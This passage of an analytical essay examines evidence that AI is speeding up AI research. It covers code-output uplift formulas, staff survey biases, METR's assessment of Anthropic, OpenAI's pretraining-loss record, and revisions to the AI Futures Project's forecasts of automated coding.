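| σ | Implied coding uplift | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (hard to replace) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (the formula above) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 (easy to replace) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

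The last column hardly changes. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers spend less time coding, so AI must have made them extremely fast at it for them to produce eight times as much, and they can spend the time saved on everything else. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of their time on it, so a smaller speedup explains the same output. The two effects happen to cancel almost exactly when code output grows about 7.4-fold, which is close to the actual eightfold increase.

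Kwa's result is much more sensitive to β, which he sets to one half for simplicity, though he says he is quite unsure of it. The first formula gives an uplift of 1.9 if researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, and 4.3 if they used to spend 70%.

It also assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Suppose a researcher who once wrote 1,000 lines a week now writes 8,000. If AI takes 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job, they do the work of about 5,300 old ones. If half of that is dashboards and one-off tools that hardly matter, about 2,700 are left. Useful code would then have grown 2.7-fold, and research output by the square root of that, or about 1.6-fold. If coding was only 30% of the job, research output would have grown by about a third.

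Nate Rush, one of several people at METR who disagree with Kwa, thinks discounts close to those two are plausible. He finds an uplift of 2 believable but thinks Kwa changed his mind too much because of a single number. The discounts also make the result less robust. With 2.7 times as much code instead of 8, changing σ from 0.5 to 2 moves the uplift from about 1.8 to 1.5.

Kwa adjusts his estimate for the possibility that AI makes code wordier. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. Correcting for the middle of that range, and assuming that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, Kwa gets an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. But he points out that AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code when output was 2.5 times the old level, and that newer models don't seem much wordier, so most of the growth since then must have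 a cause other than wordiness.

That answers the point about wordiness well, but it doesn't address code of little value, which people probably write more of as coding gets easier. Kwa assumes that researchers divide their time sensibly, so if they write eight times as much code, it must be worth writing. But they may write it because it's fun. In the 2025 trial, developers kept using AI even though it was slowing them down.

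Correcting for other omissions would raise the estimate. If AI also made the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as fast, the 2.8 would rise to 3.2. Kwa's own central estimate is about 2.5, and he thinks an uplift below 2 is unlikely. The code counts strongly suggest that AI was helping, but given Rush's discounts and some doubt about β, they are consistent with an uplift anywhere from about 1.3 to more than 3.

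### Whether a constant bias would matter

Even if staff exaggerate, their answers might still show how fast uplift is growing, just as a bathroom scale that always reads two kilograms too high still shows how much weight someone has gained. Forecasters who extrapolate uplift to predict a date rely on something like this argument. They usually track the gain, which is the uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means no help. If uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, the gain rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months.

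Whether a constant bias cancels out depends on what is constant.

| How staff exaggerate | True uplift when they said 1.25 | True uplift when they said 4 | Growth in the true gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1.25 | 4 | 12-fold |
| They triple the gain | 1.08 | 2 | 12-fold |
| Their answers are 1.2 times too high | 1.04 | 3.3 | 56-fold |
| Their answers are 1.4 times too high | 0.89 | 2.9 | From a loss to a gain |

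The argument works only if people exaggerate the gain by a fixed factor. If they instead exaggerate the whole uplift by a fixed factor, the true gain grew faster than the surveys suggest, or started out negative. The last row roughly matches what METR found in 2025, when developers who thought they were working at 1.2 times their normal speed were working at 0.84 times that speed. One trial can't show which pattern is more common.

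A bias that changes over time would be a bigger problem, and there are reasons to expect one. As AI gets better at producing dashboards and websites, people will make more of them, which will raise the speedup they report more than it raises the value of their work. Staff who haven't written code by hand for a year may also forget how long it took. But people may become better at judging the speedup as they gain experience with AI or read about the 2025 trial, as METR's staff had.

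The doubling time also depends on the starting figure. If the first figure was 1.5, as in the August 2025 survey, the gain grew sixfold over the seven months and doubled every 2.7 months instead of every two. From spring to autumn, the reported uplift rose from 4 to 12, so the gain took slightly more than three and a half months to double.

Other measures also show growth, at different speeds. METR asked its 349 respondents the same question about March 2025 and March 2026, and the medians were 1.3 and 2. The gain over 1 therefore doubled about every seven months, though respondents gave the 2025 figure from memory a year later. Putting Anthropic's quarterly code counts into Kwa's formula gives uplifts of 1.6, 2.4 and 2.8, so by this measure the gain doubled about every three and a half months. Some of the difference may be real, since Anthropic's staff get new models before anyone else.

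Cotra notes that the uplift of 12 that staff reported in autumn 2026 is close to the labour uplift of about 10 that Anthropic's measured capability growth seems to require. If the true figure was about 10, staff were overstating the gain (the uplift minus 1) only slightly, at 11 instead of 9. But if uplift in the spring was 1.55, as Greenblatt estimated, they were overstating the gain more than fivefold then, at 3 instead of 0.55. So either the bias shrank a great deal in half a year, in which case the surveys can't be used to measure growth, or at least one of the two estimates is badly wrong.

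## Measuring whether AI progress as a whole has sped up

Staff surveys and code counts measure how much faster people work. If faster work has led to faster research, a company's models should also be improving faster, and anyone with the company's test scores can check whether they are. METR did this at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. It concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI had caused most of the change. METR published data for the speedup but almost none for AI's share of it.

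### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time staff, worked from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

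METR saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models and records of training compute, headcount and AI use. According to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026), it also saw data on each stage of training and Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. But METR couldn't freely use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and the company could turn down its requests (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

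### The measured trend

The public part of the case rests on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index can keep rising after models have solved some of its benchmarks. Its points have no natural unit, so "twice as fast" is meaningful only if a point represents roughly the same amount of progress at every level. The best reason to think it does is that Anthropic's scores rose in a nearly straight line until early 2026.

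EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) and Bot Mutiny give the same estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Acceleration since October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI scores of Anthropic's models, METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same scores, analysed in other ways | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
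| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

At 1.9 times the old rate, one year brings as much progress as nearly two years did before. METR's comparison period for its overall judgement runs from March 2024 to October 2025, longer than the twelve months in Cotra's summary. That judgement covers only "well-specified" tasks, meaning tasks with a clear goal and a way to check the result.

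The 95% interval assumes that the main analysis is right. Other reasonable choices extend the range down to 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration. One such choice is where to put the bend in the line. When Anthropic did a similar analysis for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the slope rose 1.86-fold if the bend came at Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.28-fold if it came at Opus 4.6, the next model in the series. METR had half a year of additional models, and its estimate is close to the lower figure.

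The public models' scores alone could be explained by a single jump at Mythos followed by growth at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found a compromise that also fits well, in which scores jump at Mythos and then rise 1.63 times as fast as before. They also noticed that two of the unreleased models share dates with public ones and score within two points of them, perhaps because each pair is two versions of the same model. If so, the two unreleased models add less information than two separate models would.

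The difference between a jump and a steeper slope matters for takeoff because only a steeper slope suggests that research itself has become faster. A company can get a jump by training one unusually large model, but it then has to do something else to keep up the pace.

### A slow baseline

An acceleration is a ratio, so it can be large because recent progress was fast or because earlier progress was slow. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's scores used to grow comparatively slowly, which may have inflated the estimate of 1.9. The lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers fits this explanation. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the gap: Anthropic's older scores may understate how good its models were, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

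In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a more specific explanation, that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did. Progress at the frontier doubled in speed in 2024, when OpenAI began training "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such speedup until late 2025, when they had one of about the same size. If AI were now doubling the speed of research on top of the gains from reasoning, nostalgebraist argues, the frontier should be moving four times as fast as before 2024, but each company seems to have sped up only once.

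This is the best alternative explanation for the break in late 2025. It would also explain why the estimate for all developers is lower, since companies that had sped up earlier would have a faster baseline.

OpenAI's public scores are a weak test of the idea of a single speedup. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's best models gained 3.2 points in the six months from o3 to GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, and 8.3 points in the next five months, up to GPT-5.4 Pro. The pace tripled, which looks like a second speedup, but the ratio falls to about 1.6 if the dividing line is moved back two months, to the original GPT-5. The uncertainty around each score is also three to five points wide, as large as the first gain.

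### Benchmarks and training compute

Companies train their models on tasks that resemble the benchmarks, so scores may rise faster than general ability. Epoch AI found a sign of this in the earlier acceleration. Progress sped up on three of its four measures but not on the fourth, which is based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of setting. AECI scores could also be rising faster than general ability, and METR lists overfitting to benchmarks among the reasons its estimate may be too high.

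METR's evidence from public models has a related problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that this progress is becoming harder to measure. New tests are easiest to write for problems with checkable answers, and an index made from such tests could start rising twice as fast while progress on vaguer work, such as choosing a research direction, hardly sped up.

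METR is more confident about training compute. Steady growth in compute can't explain an acceleration, because the old trend already includes it. Compute would have to be growing faster than before, and METR concluded from Anthropic's records that this was not the explanation. That rules out the simplest alternative to faster research, but the acceleration could still come from other changes that need no help from AI, such as better training data, more researchers or a new method that people developed over several years.

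The Mythos jump may be an example of such a change. In April, after interviewing the people involved, Anthropic said that the gains it could identify came from human research done without significant help from AI.

### How much of it AI caused

METR thinks AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but says this estimate is substantially uncertain. The estimate is for October 2026, not for the whole year since the trend changed. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the faster progress of late 2025.

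Lifland and colleagues combine the two judgements into one estimate, a speedup of 1.7 times due to AI. This matches attributing 80% of the doubling to AI on a logarithmic scale, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74. The table repeats the calculation with other values.

| Overall acceleration | If AI causes half of it | If AI causes 80% | If AI causes all of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 2 |
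| 3 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 3 |

All nine results are consistent with METR's stated uncertainty, and they run from a modest boost to a transformation of the field.

The evidence METR describes publicly is mixed. According to EconoTimes, METR had no decisive evidence about AI's role, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff put their uplift as high as 12, because people had answered without much thought. It also found that AI had not yet carried out any major, high-impact piece of model training on its own. That doesn't exclude a large effect, as METR had pointed out in its review of the February survey.

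Anthropic's own estimate was similar, although its public wording suggested otherwise. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still thought it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

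The wording has practical consequences because Anthropic's safety policy uses a factor of 2 as a threshold. According to Cotra, the company counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" once it reaches twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed this line, whereas the company told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently" do so. No existing measurement is precise enough to distinguish 1.97 from 2.03. METR's baseline is also a nineteen-month average, not the fastest sustained rate, so a doubling on METR's measure could fall short of the threshold.

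### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the assessment. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, but it reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for those conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

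Outsiders can therefore check one of the two main claims much more fully than the other. The AECI chart is public, so dprkay could fit other lines to it, and outsiders can compare it with public scores. For AI's share, they have only METR's conclusion. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the full version, confirms that Anthropic removed the reasons for that conclusion.

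Mowshowitz takes the redactions to mean that METR has a stronger case than it could publish. He may be right, but METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. The 80% is best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders. It deserves some weight, particularly since, according to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. But no one outside the two organisations can retrace the reasoning behind it.

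### From overall progress to researchers' speed

Cotra estimates that AI would have to make researchers about 10 times faster to double the overall pace of progress. The calculation has three steps, each with its own assumptions. All three also depend on the assumption that an AECI score rises in proportion to the number of times effective compute has doubled.

The first step goes from overall progress to software. The growth rates of training compute and software efficiency add up to that of effective compute. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to supply all of the extra progress:

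software speedup = 1 + (overall acceleration − 1) ÷ software's share of normal progress

If software normally supplies half of progress, doubling the overall rate requires software to improve 3 times as fast. If it supplies two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

In the second step, software progress comes from labour and from compute for experiments:

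research effort = labour^α × experiment compute^(1 − α)

Cotra assumes that labour and chips are equally important, which makes α one half. Because AI speeds up labour but adds no chips, the labour uplift must then be the square of the software speedup, so a software speedup of 2 to 3 implies a labour uplift of 4 to 9. This estimate changes a great deal with α.

| Importance of labour (α) | Uplift needed for software 2 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | 3 times as fast |
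|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 | 39 |
| 0.5 (Cotra's assumption) | 4 | 6.3 | 9 |
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |

These values of α could explain an earlier disagreement. In the spring, Anthropic implied that doubling its overall pace would take an uplift of about 40, while Greenblatt thought about 5 would be enough. The formula gives nearly the same two uplifts for making software progress three times as fast, with an α of 0.3 and 0.7 respectively. Anthropic and Greenblatt may not have calculated it this way, but a moderate disagreement about the importance of labour can produce an eightfold difference in the uplift required.

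Cotra's last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Normally, growth in staff and chips makes up for this. When software improves faster, researchers use up the easy ideas faster, but the human workforce grows no faster than before. AI's help therefore has to keep increasing to hold progress at its new speed. For this reason, Cotra raises the estimate from a range of 4–9 to about 10, without giving a formula.

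Figures from other forecasts show that the adjustment is about the right size. Suppose software efficiency normally roughly triples each year, and each doubling takes 24% more research effort than the last, which is the AI Futures Model's central estimate. If software improves 2.5 times as fast as normal, the uplift needed is 6.3 at the start, about 11 after six months and about 18 after a year. So an uplift of 10 is reasonable if AI has been driving the acceleration for several months, but too low if it has been doing so for a full year.

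The size of the overall acceleration matters more than any of this. If AI progress as a whole is 1.3 times as fast, which is METR's low figure, software progress needs to be only 1.6 times as fast and labour 2.6 times, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If overall progress is 3 times as fast, software progress needs to be 5 times as fast and labour 25 times.

Cotra's formula also leaves out that AI can reduce the compute needed to get the same results by choosing experiments well, even if it doesn't make anyone faster. Halving the compute needed for every experiment would be equivalent to doubling experiment compute, and would lower the labour uplift needed to triple software progress from 9 to 4.5. Jaffe and Sherburn measured reductions of about this size on small, well-defined research tasks, but nobody has measured them across a whole company. If some experiments can't be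 run with less compute or in less time, though, even an unlimited labour uplift might not be enough to triple software progress.

### When AI's help began

The same formula can be used in reverse to estimate overall progress from the uplift that staff reported. In August 2025 they reported an uplift of 1.5, whose square root is about 1.2, so software would have improved about 1.2 times as fast as normal and overall progress would have been about 1.1 times as fast. Even if the staff were exactly right, AI was not helping nearly enough to double the pace of progress that autumn. Their figure of 12 for October 2026 gives an overall acceleration of 2.2, or somewhat less after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

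This makes a single steeper line since October 2025 hard to explain. If AI's contribution grew from very little to most of the acceleration while the total stayed constant, the other causes must have faded about as fast. The published scores are consistent with three explanations. A late switch to large-scale reinforcement learning could have brought a burst of easy gains that ran out just as AI's help became substantial. Progress may instead have sped up gradually through the year, with too few models to show the curve. Or AI's share may be smaller than METR thinks, and most of the acceleration may still come from whatever started it.

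### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

A second line of evidence comes from OpenAI and uses a different measure, pretraining loss. In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection. Its *loss* measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, the logarithm of the number of equally likely continuations the model is in effect choosing between.

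In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record and proposed loss as a shared measure for AI developers. He acknowledged that this would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for common safety standards outweighed that. In a reply included in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI and said this was more than Anthropic had shared.

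The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the models never trained on. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

In the METR post *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in the record, leaving out one internal model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. After a bend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

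Loss avoids some of the weaknesses of AECI. A company can't easily tune a model to private code kept out of the training data, and there is no top score for models to reach. Standard scaling laws predict the opposite of the acceleration. Under those laws, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the loss that training can still remove, so steady growth in compute brings smaller and smaller declines.

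But a sevenfold change in the rate at which loss falls exaggerates the acceleration of AI progress as a whole. Loss tracks pretraining, and much recent progress came from the reinforcement learning that follows it. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, although o3 scored 22 points higher on a capability index. Loss therefore understated progress before 2026, so the old rate is too low a baseline for measuring the change in overall progress.

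Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point about reinforcement learning in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and replied to Pachocki's curve by publishing Anthropic's own, which also shows loss falling over time.

### Whether AI caused the drop

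The loss record does not show who or what produced the improvements. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) explains them without assuming that AI helped. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model codenamed Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. After that, gw suggests, OpenAI could quickly train larger models because it had more chips than its earlier runs had used. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra were long enough for such a run.

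OpenAI's numbers support the first part of this explanation. Loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, about as much as the fitted line falls from 2022 to February 2026. Pretraining must therefore have improved very little for most of the three years after GPT-4, so almost any return to a normal pace would look dramatic by comparison.

A rough calculation shows how much measured acceleration catching up alone could produce. Suppose OpenAI made no pretraining progress for the last 24 of the 39 months before February 2026. The measured rate over the whole 39 months would be about 0.4 times normal. Suppose OpenAI then made up the missing two years in nine months, while also making normal progress. That is 33 months of progress in nine, or about 3.7 times the normal rate. The measured rate would have risen more than ninefold without any contribution from AI. This estimate is probably too high,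 because some of the research from those two years would have overlapped or failed to work at scale, but catching up could still easily explain a sevenfold change.

Better data could also have lowered the loss. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with each year's public methods and data from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better model designs. They used far less compute than OpenAI does, and their comparison ends before the bend. Still, a company that found better code to train on would see its loss on code fall even if its research had not sped up. AI may have helped to find or write that data, so this explanation doesn't rule out a contribution from AI.

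The calculation by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham is good evidence that something changed in OpenAI's pretraining in early 2026, but it gives little support to METR's 80% for Anthropic. Pachocki expects the larger effect to come later, and thinks fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably arrive in an avalanche as soon as 2027, as they have in mathematics. Later models should help distinguish between the explanations. If gw is right, loss will fall more slowly once OpenAI has used up its backlog of ideas and spare chips, whereas growing help from AI could keep it falling at the new rate or faster.

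## Revising the forecast as measurements arrive

The AI Futures Project changed its published forecasts three times in 2026. In April and August the forecasters looked for better evidence about when AI would automate coding and checked how far events had fallen behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In November, after METR published its assessment of Anthropic, they threw out every simulated future that didn't fit METR's estimate.

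| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder (AC) | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | No later than 2027 | No later than 2027 |

The last row follows from their forecast that a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027, because a SAR must also meet the requirements for an AC. Lifland's date therefore moved by at least two years in twelve weeks.

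### Replacing the time horizon

In April the forecasters still relied on METR's time horizons. METR's revised measurements showed faster growth, and Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up the fast pace that began in 2024. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. At a constant pace, ten doublings would take 40 months on Kokotajlo's new figure instead of 55. Kokotajlo also lowered his requirement for an AC from three-year tasks to one-year tasks, which removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

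By August they wanted a better anchor, because nobody knows what time horizon an AC would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. The horizon also depends heavily on the choice of tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the 50% horizon about 20 times higher on software tasks with results that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. The author had expected a factor of 4. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon is a half or a third of METR's figure. The horizon is therefore 40 to 60 times longer on the easiest of these three sets of tasks than on the hardest, a difference of about two years of progress at four months per doubling.

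Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, found an even larger gap between benchmarks and real work. At 80% success, estimates based on METR's trend were 33 times the horizon that OpenAI measured on its internal work, and 41 times Google's. Naam takes this as evidence against forecasts of imminent superintelligence. The gap is certainly a reason not to forecast from time horizons, but an analyst can measure how much AI helps programmers without knowing its horizon. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, which is more troubling for the forecasters.

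### A model with three inputs

The forecasters' preferred replacement is coding uplift. In the simplest version, they assume that the gain from AI, which is uplift minus 1, grows exponentially until it reaches the level of an AC:

time to AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1))

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that in August Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift at AC at 20. The gain (uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19. That takes log₂(19), or 4.25, doublings, so the AC arrives after 21 months, in May 2028. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

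| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Time from August 2026 | AC date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |

The last row uses the value from the full AI Futures Model. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32 delays the AC by less than four months, so forecasters no longer need to know exactly what an AC looks like. How much AI helps today matters more, and the evidence on that is poor. The higher of the two speedups in METR's second trial was 1.2, while Anthropic's staff reported an uplift of 4 in the spring, and these two values give dates twenty months apart.

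Kokotajlo also had to choose a doubling time. Taken literally, Anthropic's surveys imply that the gain doubled about every two months. But the last survey was about Claude Mythos Preview, which was well above the company's long-term trend. The forecasters corrected for this by treating Mythos as if it had come out when the trend would have reached its level. This spreads the same growth over about a year and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months. Kokotajlo raised this to 5 months, partly out of respect for Lifland and Greenblatt, who both sensed that growth was slower. The increase added six months to his forecast.

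The August update also introduced revenue as an anchor. The leading AI company's annualised revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), about a year's progress at the rate the forecasters assumed. They extended that relationship and guessed how much a company with an AC would earn. Companies measure revenue far more carefully than uplift, but revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. The forecasters expected annual revenue growth to slow from tenfold to between fivefold and sevenfold.

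With Kokotajlo's inputs, the methods based on time horizons, uplift and revenue all gave similar AC dates, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. This agreement is weak support because one person chose the inputs to all three methods, and the forecasters admitted they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. Their forecasts were also still far apart. Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Halstead, the third forecaster, had a median of January 2029.

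### Scoring the scenario

A forecaster can also update by comparing events with a scenario's dated predictions. If events are moving at three-quarters of the scenario's speed, the forecaster can lengthen the rest of its timeline by a third.

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Lifland and Kokotajlo compared how much each quantity had changed with how much they had predicted it would. For example, they had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. But OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the $18 billion they had predicted. In February 2026, they judged that overall progress was running at about 65% of the AI 2027 scenario's pace.

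At that pace, takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, rather than filling 2027 as in the scenario. The scenario has coding automated about 21 months after its publication in April 2025. Dividing 21 by 0.65 gives 32 months, which puts the start of takeoff in December 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo then allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, which moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

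By August their estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%. The same division puts coding automation between March and October 2027. Some of the increase may have come from dropping the old benchmark predictions for mid-2025 from the list, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result was poor.

The score also depends on several other choices. The February figure was an average over categories of prediction. Across individual predictions, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 1.04 times the predicted pace if the prediction is taken from a typical run of the 2025 model, but at 0.66 times if it is taken from the erroneous curve on the widely shared graph. The list of predictions also includes company valuations and public attention, which are weak evidence of how well AI does research.

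AI's contribution to software progress matters most for takeoff, and in August it scored far lower than the other measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo had no measurement of it, so they compared their prediction with a newer estimate of their own. They now thought AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had believed when they wrote the scenario. They estimated that its contribution only reached the scenario's starting level by the end of 2025.

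Three months later, in November, Lifland and colleagues read METR's figures as putting the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. In August, sixteen months after the scenario was published, progress at 70% to 90% of its pace had meant being roughly two to five months behind. AI research can't have gained seven to ten months on the scenario in three months. The August score averaged many measures and the November comparison used one, so a forecaster could have stretched or shortened the scenario's calendar depending on which measure seemed most important.

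### Filtering simulated histories

Around New Year, someone who was almost certainly Kokotajlo wrote in a reply on the AI Futures Project's blog that he was eager to compare the model with real data on how much AI speeds up research before it automates coding. METR's assessment was the first good opportunity to do so. From METR's estimates, the forecasters had inferred a speedup of 1.7 due to AI. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, the chance of a speedup that large by November was less than 4%.

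The forecasters filtered the model's simulations rather than adjusting its inputs by hand to produce 1.7. Each run produces a complete history, including a figure for AI's effect on progress in November 2026. The filter keeps only the runs in which that figure matches the observation. The SAR dates in those runs are the new forecast.

If Kokotajlo's version produced 10,000 histories, fewer than 400 would reach 1.7 by November. Keeping only those would remove most of the histories in which AI's research taste improves slowly, and many in which a chip shortage cancels out the benefit of faster coding. A single observation therefore changes the distributions of all the inputs together.

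In the surviving histories, the median date for a SAR is February 2027, only three months after the update. The forecasters also tried several simpler methods.

| Method | SAR date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, filtered for a speedup of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in research taste at the recent rate | July or September 2027, depending on whether the inputs are uncertain |
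| Growth in AI's effect on software progress per ECI point | July or December 2027, depending on how much AI helped a year ago |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| A toy model by Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027, if software can keep accelerating its own improvement |
| Exponential growth in the labour uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The filtered model gives the earliest date partly because it includes the further speedup from automation, which most of the simple extrapolations leave out. In the surviving histories, AI also tends to have the research taste of a median researcher by September 2026. Tests of research taste have given mixed results, so it is unclear whether AI had reached that level by then.

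The forecasters then added a second condition, that the speedup due to AI had been 1.2 in May, and the predicted dates moved later. Going from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months means that the gain more than tripled, from 0.2 to 0.7, but histories that reach 1.7 by November usually grow even faster than that. With only the November observation, the forecasters couldn't tell a steady climb from a sudden recent jump.

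Filtering the runs is only as reliable as the model that produced them. If the model leaves out the true cause of the speedup, the surviving runs will match November's figure for the wrong reason, and their later dates will be wrong too. A result this unlikely under the model makes such a flaw more probable.

Filtering for exactly 1.7 also treats METR's rough judgement as a fact, though METR wouldn't have been surprised by an overall acceleration of only 1.3. Suppose, for simplicity, that the true speedup due to AI is either 1.7, with a prior probability of 4%, or 1.2, with a prior of 96%. If METR's findings were ten times as likely under a speedup of 1.7 as under 1.2, the probability of 1.7 would rise to 29%. If they were fifty times as likely, it would rise to 68%. People who trusted the August model should therefore have estimated a speedup somewhat below 1.7, while people who thought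 the model was too cautious had less reason to discount METR's estimate.

Lifland and colleagues all concluded, without simply adopting the filter's date, that a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) would arrive before 2028. In August even Kokotajlo had given only a 50% chance of a SAR before 2029.

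### Why the model missed

The forecasters examined the model's inputs and structure but reached no firm conclusion. One of their leading possible explanations concerns coding by AI that falls just short of an AC. If such an AI already lets researchers run many more useful experiments, a model that places most of the benefit after full automation will underestimate acceleration before then.

Their history makes this plausible. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project lowered its estimates of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated, and November's evidence counts most directly against that change. The forecasters also calculate that each recent ECI point must have raised AI's contribution to software progress by a larger factor than earlier points did. Redwood Research had likewise moved towards thinking that AI becomes useful at a lower level of capability than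 it had expected.

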